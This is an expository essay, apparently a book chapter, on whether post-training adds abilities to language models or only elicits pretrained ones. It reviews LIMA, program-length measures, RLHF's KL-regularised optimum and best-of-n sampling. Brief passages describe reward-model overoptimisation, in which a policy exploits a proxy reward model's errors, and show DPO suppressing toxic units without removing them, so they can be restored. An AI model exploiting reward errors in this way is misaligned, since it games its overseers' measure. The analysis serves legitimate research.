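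## How little training turns a base model into an assistant?

A prompt can turn a base model into an assistant, but only while the prompt is there. Changing what the model does by default requires training. If a base model answers questions well after training on a thousand examples, it must have learned most of what it knows in pretraining.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for later training, teaches it which format to use with users. They inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant, and tested this by training a model on such a set.

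### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to website wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform style, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

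Zhou and colleagues used only a thousand examples, but these contain about 750,000 tokens, more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. Human preferences also had some influence on the data. Zhou and colleagues took only top answers to highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, and each answer needed a score of at least 10, so the website's users had already cast thousands of votes on the training data.

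Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as better or equally good 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These percentages include ties, so they overstate how often the workers preferred LIMA's answer. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time.

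The results show that a thousand good examples can produce an assistant that people like about as much as some commercial ones. Zhou and colleagues thought this strongly supported their hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models. A direct test would have applied RLHF to LLaMa 65B as well. The only competitor that shared LIMA's base was a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. People preferred LIMA, so the choice of examples mattered more than the number.

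The ratings are also weak evidence of performance on difficult tasks. The prompts included a request for advice about a clever six-year-old who found her classmates boring, and one for a comedy routine about an electricity company. Crowd workers agreed 82% of the time (with half credit when only one called a tie), but people can agree on which advice sounds better without being able to check it.

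LIMA's conversation tests are more informative. None of the model's 1,000 training examples had a follow-up question, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on one of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to understand what "it" refers to in a second question, so the base model must already have had most of that ability. The URIAL prompt had the same weakness, and adding follow-up questions to its examples also helped.

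Even if a little training is enough to make a good assistant, more might still add something. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa and found that training it on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve its answers. But ChatGPT graded those answers for helpfulness, and its grades might not reflect an improvement in mathematics.

### More examples, better mathematics

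Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with right answers, covering school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, reaching 10,000 or more for some tasks.

Scores kept rising on all of them. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted the results with a power law,

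$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Under this law, multiplying the examples by ten always multiplies the score by the same factor. If $b$ were 5, that factor would be about 1.6, enough to take a model from 30% to 48%. The law can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%, and each curve rests on only a handful of training runs. But the scores clearly hadn't levelled off at 100 or 1,000 examples.

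They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were better, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues had written for their own judges. The mathematics rows of the table are a reason to be cautious about preference ratings.

| | LIMA's examples | Examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
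| Mathematics: correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics: preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge almost always preferred the model that gave wrong answers far more often. Human judges might have done better, but LIMA's success with crowd workers doesn't show how well the model would have done on problems like these.

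To find out what improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, which supports the part of the hypothesis about format. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic, however, kept falling with more examples. The researchers concluded that a model doesn't learn all its capabilities in pretraining, because it can improve its reasoning, "or learn to apply it effectively", in post-training.

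The dispute over RLHF is about those two possibilities, and the experiment doesn't separate them because it measured only one attempt per question. If Llama 3 was at all like the Olmo 3 base model, which solved nearly every GSM8K problem within 16 attempts, much of the rise in its scores came from producing correct solutions it could already find, but more often. The critics' results refute the idea that a few examples bring out everything a base model can do, but they don't show that the later examples added abilities.

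Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn facts from after its pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama 3 8B. Before they supplied any of the news, the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a copy trained on multi-step questions answered 32%. That training contained no news from after the cutoff, so the copy must have become better at guessing, or at recalling things that were in the pretraining data despite the cutoff. When they supplied the news, the copy learned and used it more effectively than the base model did. Fine-tuning can therefore put new facts into a model, but this was supervised training on the facts themselves, and RLHF has no comparable source of news.

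### Changing only the last layer

Another test of whether post-training is superficial is how much of its effect a shallow change can reproduce. A language model passes text through many layers to produce a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises the text so far. A final matrix, $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) adjusted only $W$ in a Llama 2 base model until its predictions were as close as possible to those of Meta's RLHF model, Llama-2-chat.

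| | Base | New last layer only | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 7B (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness of answers, 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new last layer made the base models as safe as the chat models on this test. On average it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, including nearly all of the TruthfulQA gain for the 7B model. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples did much less, and it made the answers to harmful requests worse, raising the 7B model's harmfulness score from 3.84 to 4.63. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, which apparently wasn't enough for Llama 2.

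An example from Chen and colleagues suggests how changing only the last layer can help with mathematics. The problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With the new last layer, the model began with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out \$204, \$160 and \$330. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a different opening can lead the unchanged layers to do a different calculation. The model then added the three amounts incorrectly, getting \$894 instead of \$694, while Llama-2-chat got the right answer.

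Chen and colleagues regard the remaining gap as evidence that alignment also involves deeper knowledge, such as an ability to reason and to combine information. Llama-2-chat must differ from the base model in its earlier layers in ways that matter for mathematics, but those differences need not add an ability. A prompt also changes what every layer computes, and it can bring out skills the model already had. To support their view, they would need to show that the base model still made such mistakes with a good prompt and many attempts.

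### How many bits are missing?

Zhou and colleagues counted training examples, and Chen and colleagues limited which layer could change. These measures can't be converted into each other, so the two sides could agree on every result and still disagree about whether a change was small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a common unit, the length of a computer program in bits.

They define a task $T$ by its inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

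$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

To solve 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model, a program would have to contain a good deal of English as well as arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. Now suppose the program can use a model with parameters $\theta$ for free:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

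This second quantity measures what the model still lacks. If the model can do the task when given a short prompt, the program needs only that prompt and a few lines of code. If the model needs training, the program can contain compressed training examples, train the model on them, and then answer the questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

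Some very short programs worked well, including the 4,358-bit (545-byte) program for GSM8K. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. In general, prompts worked best when the program had to be very short, and training examples worked best at medium lengths. The longest programs contained new parameters.

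Pretraining made these results possible. With the best program found, an Olmo 3 7B network with random parameters scored 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained network scored 67.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that code can check, the best score was 26.6% for the random network and 68.5% for the pretrained one.

This explains how both camps could be right about their own experiments. Zhou and colleagues showed that a pretrained model improves a lot with little information. Raghavendra and colleagues studied a different part of the same curve, asking how much information it takes before the score stops rising. Olmo 3 32B needed 545 bytes to reach 72.2% on GSM8K and no more than about 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4%, so the last six points took up to 275 times as much information. Even much longer programs hardly improved on that. The adaptation will seem superficial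 to someone who cares about the first 72 points, but not to someone who cares about the last few. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a threshold because they see no principled way to choose one.

They are more critical of Chen and colleagues. When they changed only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B, they got neither short programs nor high scores. They also see no reason to reserve "superficial" for changes to the last layer, since a short prompt can do better by affecting every layer.

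The effect of post-training is harder to interpret. It raised the best score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. It also made the programs much shorter, because the post-trained models came close to their best scores with hardly any help. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see this shortening as what it means for post-training to bring out what a model learned in pretraining.

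That fits the shorter programs better than the higher scores. If post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach, a long enough program should have brought the pretrained SmolLM3 to 82.8% too, but they found none that did. They may have missed one, since they tried only a few methods, and for the same reason all their program lengths are upper bounds. The bound for SmolLM3's best GSM8K score before post-training, about 50 billion bits, is certainly loose. It comes from storing a new copy of all the model's parameters, although the data used to train that copy takes only about 30 million bits by their estimate. A program containing the data and the training code should give the same result at less than a thousandth of the length.

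The higher scores may also reflect new information. The post-training data for both models included material made from GSM8K's training questions and from the kinds of instruction in IFEval. The "pretrained" SmolLM3 was taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining, and its developers trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began. The post-training data came to 37.5 billion tokens. Some of the 24-point gain on GSM8K could therefore come from this extra pretraining, and none of it can be credited to RLHF in particular.

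A more basic limit of measuring program length is that a short program can run for a very long time. Hopper, the simulated robot, needed very little human feedback because it learned its backflip mostly by practice. The definition gives the right answer for Hopper, since the program would be about as short without the robot's initial network, which evidently contributed nothing. But a language model might start from what it learned in pretraining, practice for a long time, and end up with abilities it could not have shown beforehand in any reasonable number of attempts. A short program would still describe the whole process. So if post-training supplies only a few kilobytes of information, the knowledge must have come from somewhere else, but we can't conclude that the model already had every ability it ended up with.

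### Training without human labels

If human feedback mainly brings out what a model already knows about good answers, we might be able to replace the feedback with the model's own judgements. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this with a method called internal coherence maximization. They gave a base model a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searched for the set of true-or-false labels that maximised

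$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The first part measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ from the claim $x_i$ and all the other labelled claims. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A. The constant $\alpha$ sets their relative weight.

Suppose one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. If the model is given the first claim labelled "true", it will predict "true" for the second, because the same idea of harmlessness explains both. Labels that follow an idea the model already has are therefore easier to predict from one another than random labels. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score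 $U$. The rule against contradictions stops it from labelling every claim true.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on these labels and measured how often it judged new claims correctly.

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
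| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The model's own labels were almost as good as correct ones, and slightly better than ordinary human labels for helpfulness. On the blog posts, people scored only 60%. When given the 14-conversation prompt from Askell and colleagues, the same base models often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks, even though they evidently had most of the knowledge they needed.

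The method fails when the model can't know what people want. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to label the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance. The model could easily have learned the preference from a few human labels, so human feedback can supply information even when it adds no skill.

Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a full assistant. They used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it for reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two did equally well on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better.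 Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, did the scoring, so the comparison doesn't measure how often either assistant solved problems correctly.

This is strong evidence that a recent base model has already learned much of what people want from an assistant. It is weaker evidence about GPT-3, because Claude 4 Sonnet may have learned what "helpful, harmless, and honest" means partly from web text written by earlier RLHF models. The experiment also replaced only the human labels. Both assistants still went through reinforcement learning, so both could have gained abilities from practising against a reward model. People still chose the prompts and wrote the description of what counts as better. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, similarly describes the search for coherent labels as unsupervised but the training pipeline as a whole as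 semi-supervised.

### What changes inside the model

The evidence so far comes from what models write, but researchers can also compare a model's internal workings before and after training. This might show whether training built new mechanisms or redirected existing ones.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 units. A unit has a "key", which determines how strongly it responds to the current text, and a "value", which makes certain words more likely when the unit responds. They found some units whose values promoted swear words and others that promoted insults such as "delusional" and "arrogant". They then used DPO to train the model to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones.

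On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic value vectors were almost unchanged. Very small changes to many other parameters had shifted the model's internal state so that the toxic units responded less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic units by ten, the score went back up to 0.458.

Preference training had therefore bypassed the old ability without removing it. This agrees with Harding and Sharadin's argument about hate speech, and it likewise leaves open whether the model gained a new ability. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one small model. Still, it is a reason for caution about arguments from the size of a change, such as OpenAI's argument from the 2%, because the toxicity score fell by more than half even though the parameters barely changed.

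*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers first looked for where each model stores facts. Suppose a model classifies "The city of Seattle is in France" as false. The researchers replace its internal state at one layer and one word with the state it had there when processing "The city of Paris is in France". If the model becomes more likely to answer "true", that place matters for the fact. They repeated this for every layer and word to map which places matter in each model.

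The maps of the base and post-trained Llama correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements. These figures somewhat exaggerate the agreement, because Du and colleagues first set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero. Still, post-training clearly didn't change where the model stores the facts.

Du and colleagues then copied internal states from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, while states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old ways of representing knowledge and also develops new ones. This is the clearest sign in these comparisons that post-training adds something to the model. But representing a fact in a new way doesn't mean the model has learned a new fact, and they didn't test whether the new representations let the model do anything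 it couldn't do before.

The model's internal representation of truthfulness changed little. In both versions, the difference between the average internal state on true statements and on false ones pointed in much the same direction, and the researchers could use one model's direction to influence the other. The analogous direction for refusing harmful requests did change. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's didn't work well in the post-trained one. Refusal may therefore be partly elicited and partly new. Perhaps the base model could already refuse when given the right internal signal, and post-training developed a better signal.

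Du and colleagues were less successful at explaining confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", units that help control how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These were largely the same before and after post-training, so they can't explain why post-trained models tend to be overconfident.

A more direct approach would be to list all the concepts a model represents, before and after training, and look for new ones. Researchers often make such lists with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this first but abandoned it after some months. Two autoencoders trained on the same copy of a model found vastly different features, so a feature that seemed new after post-training might have come from the autoencoder instead.

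## How far can RLHF move a model from where it started?

Comparing a model's internals before and after training hasn't shown whether post-training adds abilities. Another approach is to use RLHF's objective to work out the limits of what training could do. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, the model that best satisfies the objective can give the same responses as the starting model, only with different probabilities. But the probabilities can change so much that a response no one would ever have seen from the starting model becomes common, so this doesn't prove that RLHF can only elicit existing abilities.

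### The ideal solution

Take a single prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives response $y$. RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

which is the average reward minus the price of moving. To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

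$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model.

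Suppose the reference model responds to the moon-landing request with another exercise 90% of the time, a dull explanation 9% of the time and a clear explanation 1% of the time, and the reward model scores these 0, 1 and 3. If $\beta$ is 1, the ideal model gives these responses 67%, 18% and 15% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is halved, and the figures become 16%, 12% and 72%.

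In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Without the penalty, the ideal model would always give the highest-scoring response, so they credit the penalty with preserving the original model's variety.

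Almost any language model is a reweighted copy of any other, so being able to read RLHF as a Bayesian update doesn't mean that everything in the finished model was already in the prior. To turn $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into another model $q$, we only need to choose the reward $r=\beta\log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Li and Liu use the same trick to write supervised fine-tuning as a reweighting. Even GPT-3 is a reweighted copy of the random network from which its pretraining began, because that network also gave every text some tiny probability. Yet no one would say that pretraining only elicited what the random network could do. How much the probabilities change therefore matters far more than the fact that the finished model is a reweighting.

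### From one in a million to one in two

For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the number $Z$ cancels and we get

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

The log odds between two responses change by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. The same holds for two kinds of response if all responses within each kind get the same reward.

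Suppose the reference model gives some kind of response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it above all other responses by the same margin. The table shows how the ideal model changes as that margin grows, and gives the KL divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Reward advantage divided by $\beta$ | Probability in the ideal model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
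| 7 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 13.8 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 18 | 98.5% | 13.5 |

The 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million, which is the head start the reward has to overcome. The 6.2 comes from

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.000001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999999}\approx 6.2.$$

Most of the change happens within a narrow range, so a slightly larger advantage can make a behaviour seem to appear suddenly.

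Someone who sampled 1,000 responses from the reference model would have a 0.1% chance of seeing one of this kind, and would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance. With a prompt that made such responses a thousand times more likely, they would still appear only once in 1,000 attempts. Anyone drawing the number of samples people normally use would conclude that the reference model couldn't produce them and that the finished model can. By the definition of "add" used here, training would have added an ability, even though the finished model is exactly the reweighted copy in the formula.

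### The distance RLHF has covered in practice

Real RLHF runs can go much further than 6.2 nats. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the KL divergence in Anthropic's experiments typically stayed below 100, which is a loose upper bound. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and one model that they deliberately over-optimised reached a KL divergence of 250.

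The KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens, so a shift of 0.1 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 200 tokens, and all of it could be changes in tone and layout. These distances therefore don't show that RLHF made one-in-a-million responses common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that a model can move in directions that don't affect the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

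If the KL divergence on a prompt is small, training can't have made a very rare kind of response common there. Training has to move a model at least 9.7 nats on a prompt to turn a one-in-a-billion kind of response into half of its answers, so a measurement of 3 nats on that prompt would rule this out. But researchers usually report an average over many prompts, and an average of 3 nats is compatible with 100 nats on a few of them.

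Anthropic's researchers asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or focuses it on some of its existing behaviours, a question they called "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They noticed that for much of the training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. We would expect this when changes to the model are small, because a small change of size $\delta$ changes the reward in proportion to $\delta$ and the KL divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$. They conjectured that as long as this relation holds, training only focuses the model on existing behaviours.

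But the linear relation between reward and the square root of the KL divergence can also hold for very large changes. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal reweighting raises the average reward by exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, however large the divergence. At 18 nats, the average response would score six standard deviations above the old average, which only about one in a billion of the old responses did. Real rewards needn't follow a normal distribution, but a straight line on Anthropic's graph doesn't by itself show that the responses were easy to find before RLHF.

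### Picking the best of many responses

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses a reward model without changing the language model. The starting model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. If this does as well as RLHF for some reasonable $n$, we have good evidence that RLHF only raised the frequency of responses the starting model could already write.

Researchers usually put the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the starting model at

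$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 3.2 nats for 64 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper limit. It is accurate if the model is unlikely to write the same response twice among the $n$ and no two responses tie on reward. It can be badly wrong when there are few possible responses. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and the reward model prefers "yes", then the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, because the most that selection can do is to make the model always answer "yes".

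Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. The ideal RLHF solution has no such limit, so it can raise the probability of a rare response much more than best-of-$n$ can at the same KL divergence from the starting model. For example, an ideal RLHF model that raises one kind of response from one in a million to half of its outputs has a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-1,360 has about the same divergence, but 1,360 samples would include that kind of response only about 0.14% of the time. We therefore can't convert an RLHF model's KL divergence into the number of samples that would have matched it.

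Direct comparisons of best-of-$n$ and PPO are more useful. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. When best-of-$n$ and PPO reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO models were further from the starting model in KL. This suggests that the extra distance brought no improvement that people noticed. But they don't report how many samples best-of-$n$ needed to match the reward of their final PPO models.

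In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI did a similar comparison with a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the 175B fine-tuned model, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against that reward model improved the answers only slightly, and combining the two methods did little better than best-of-$n$ alone. So for this task, the starting model could already produce answers at least as good as those it gave after RLHF. But RLHF might have been able to do better, because reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. OpenAI had also trained the reward model mostly on answers from the fine-tuned model and best-of-$n$, which may have made it less reliable for reinforcement learning.

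Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ in more detail, using the same kind of prompts and demonstrations as InstructGPT. To avoid paying for human judgements, they used scores from InstructGPT's 6B reward model instead, which they called "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on the 6B model's preference labels and optimised a 1.2B model against those. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement. But its gold score eventually peaked higher, which is some evidence that it reached responses that sampling didn't, or at least produced good responses more consistently across prompts.

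With either method, the gold score rose and then fell as the model began to exploit the smaller reward model's mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The starting model's first response was a confused passage about mussels. The best of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which even the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The starting model could solve the riddle within ten attempts, and further sampling only turned up answers that the small reward model overrated.

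Beirami and colleagues also show that if a judge ranks responses exactly as the reward model does, the best of $n$ responses from the starting model beats a single one at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. For three responses that is 75%, slightly more than the 73% of the time that contractors preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model. In principle, picking the best of three SFT responses could have produced that entire lead. In practice it would have taken more than three, because people don't agree perfectly with the reward model or with each other. For the best of 64, for example, the formula allows a win rate of 98%, but *WebGPT* reported 68%. Still, a 73% win rate doesn't require the RLHF model to have written anything unusual for the SFT model.

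### What the formula leaves out

Training never reaches the ideal that the formula describes. As Korbak and colleagues note, the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution with any setting of its parameters. Training also stops early. Anthropic set $\beta$ at 0.001, so low that the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Under the formula, a reward advantage of 0.0138 would then be enough to raise a response's probability from one in a million to about one half. In Anthropic's reward model, that advantage corresponds to people preferring the response 50.3% of the time. If training had come close to the ideal, tiny quirks of the reward model would have dominated the model's answers.

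Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their experiments. When they used it, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training sooner. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen distance from the starting model. So in practice, the length of training and PPO's own limit on the size of each step do most to keep a model near its starting point.

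RLHF is in one respect weaker than the formula suggests, because training can only reward responses that the model actually writes. Anthropic's main set had about 506,000 prompts. If the model had answered each of them once, without changing during training, a one-in-a-million response would have had only a 40% chance of appearing at all. The ideal model would give that response half the time, but a real one would probably never learn to give it.

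But the model changes during training, which can make very rare responses more likely. Suppose a good response needs two unusual choices, each of which the model makes once in 1,000 attempts. It will make both only once in a million. If the reward model gives some credit for the first choice alone, training can make that choice common, and the complete response will then appear about once in 1,000 attempts. The simulated driver in Enduro learned to overtake through this kind of partial credit. Whether RLHF on language models often works this way depends on whether reward models can give partial credit to half-right responses, and comparing average rewards doesn't show whether they can.

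The reference model can change too. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes the common practice of running RLHF in rounds, each using the previous round's model as its reference. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each round, but not its total distance from the original model. Suppose a one-in-a-million response has a reward advantage of $7\beta$ in every round. Its probability rises to about one in 900 after one ideal round and to 55% after two. Anthropic also ran several rounds, but trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the old one, so its reference stayed the same.

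InstructGPT's reference model was the SFT model, so even proof that reinforcement learning added nothing to the SFT model would leave open what the whole procedure added to GPT-3. OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into the final stage, so the objective it maximised differed slightly from the one in the formula.

Another omission is the source of the reward. A model that has never seen a safe's six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. If we reward only the right guess until the model gives it every time, we have reweighted its responses by 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits, which is the information needed to pick one code out of a million. The model has learned the code from whoever set the reward. RLHF rewards also carry information about people's judgements, though most of it concerns which responses are good rather than facts like the code.

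How far that information can take a model is partly measurable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence the model may spend. Once $K$ passes $\log M$ (up to a constant), moving further stops helping unless people supply more comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\log M$, so it raises the ceiling by about 41%. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model stood in for people. If the result holds for human judgements, the comparisons limit what RLHF can usefully add more tightly than the KL penalty does.

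Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on some carries over to others. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisers only on Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated the 6.7B model's news summaries 4.41 after supervised training and 5.25 after RLHF, though the RLHF summaries were longer, which probably explains some of the difference. The formula would predict no change on the news articles, because the model was never rewarded for summarising them.

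## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks add capability?

RLHF can fail to improve a model for two reasons that are hard to tell apart. The model may never produce a response worth rewarding, or the reward model may not score such a response highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) largely removes the second problem by using a program to check answers, so researchers have used it to study whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to a language model. It can, at least in small artificial tasks, but in the largest comparison on ordinary mathematics and programming problems, it mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find before training.

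### A program instead of a rater

In RLVR, a model writes an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, and a program returns a reward $r(x,y)$ of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known one, and code by running tests. Training then raises the average reward, often without a KL penalty.

Someone has to know the right answer or write the tests, but nobody has to judge the model's solution. A contractor comparing two long solutions to an olympiad problem may well prefer the wrong one, while a program that checks the final number against the known answer avoids that mistake. RLVR can therefore reward correct solutions that no available rater could have judged, though it can also reward bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. It doesn't work for a request like the moon-landing explanation, because no program can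 check whether a six-year-old would follow it.

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

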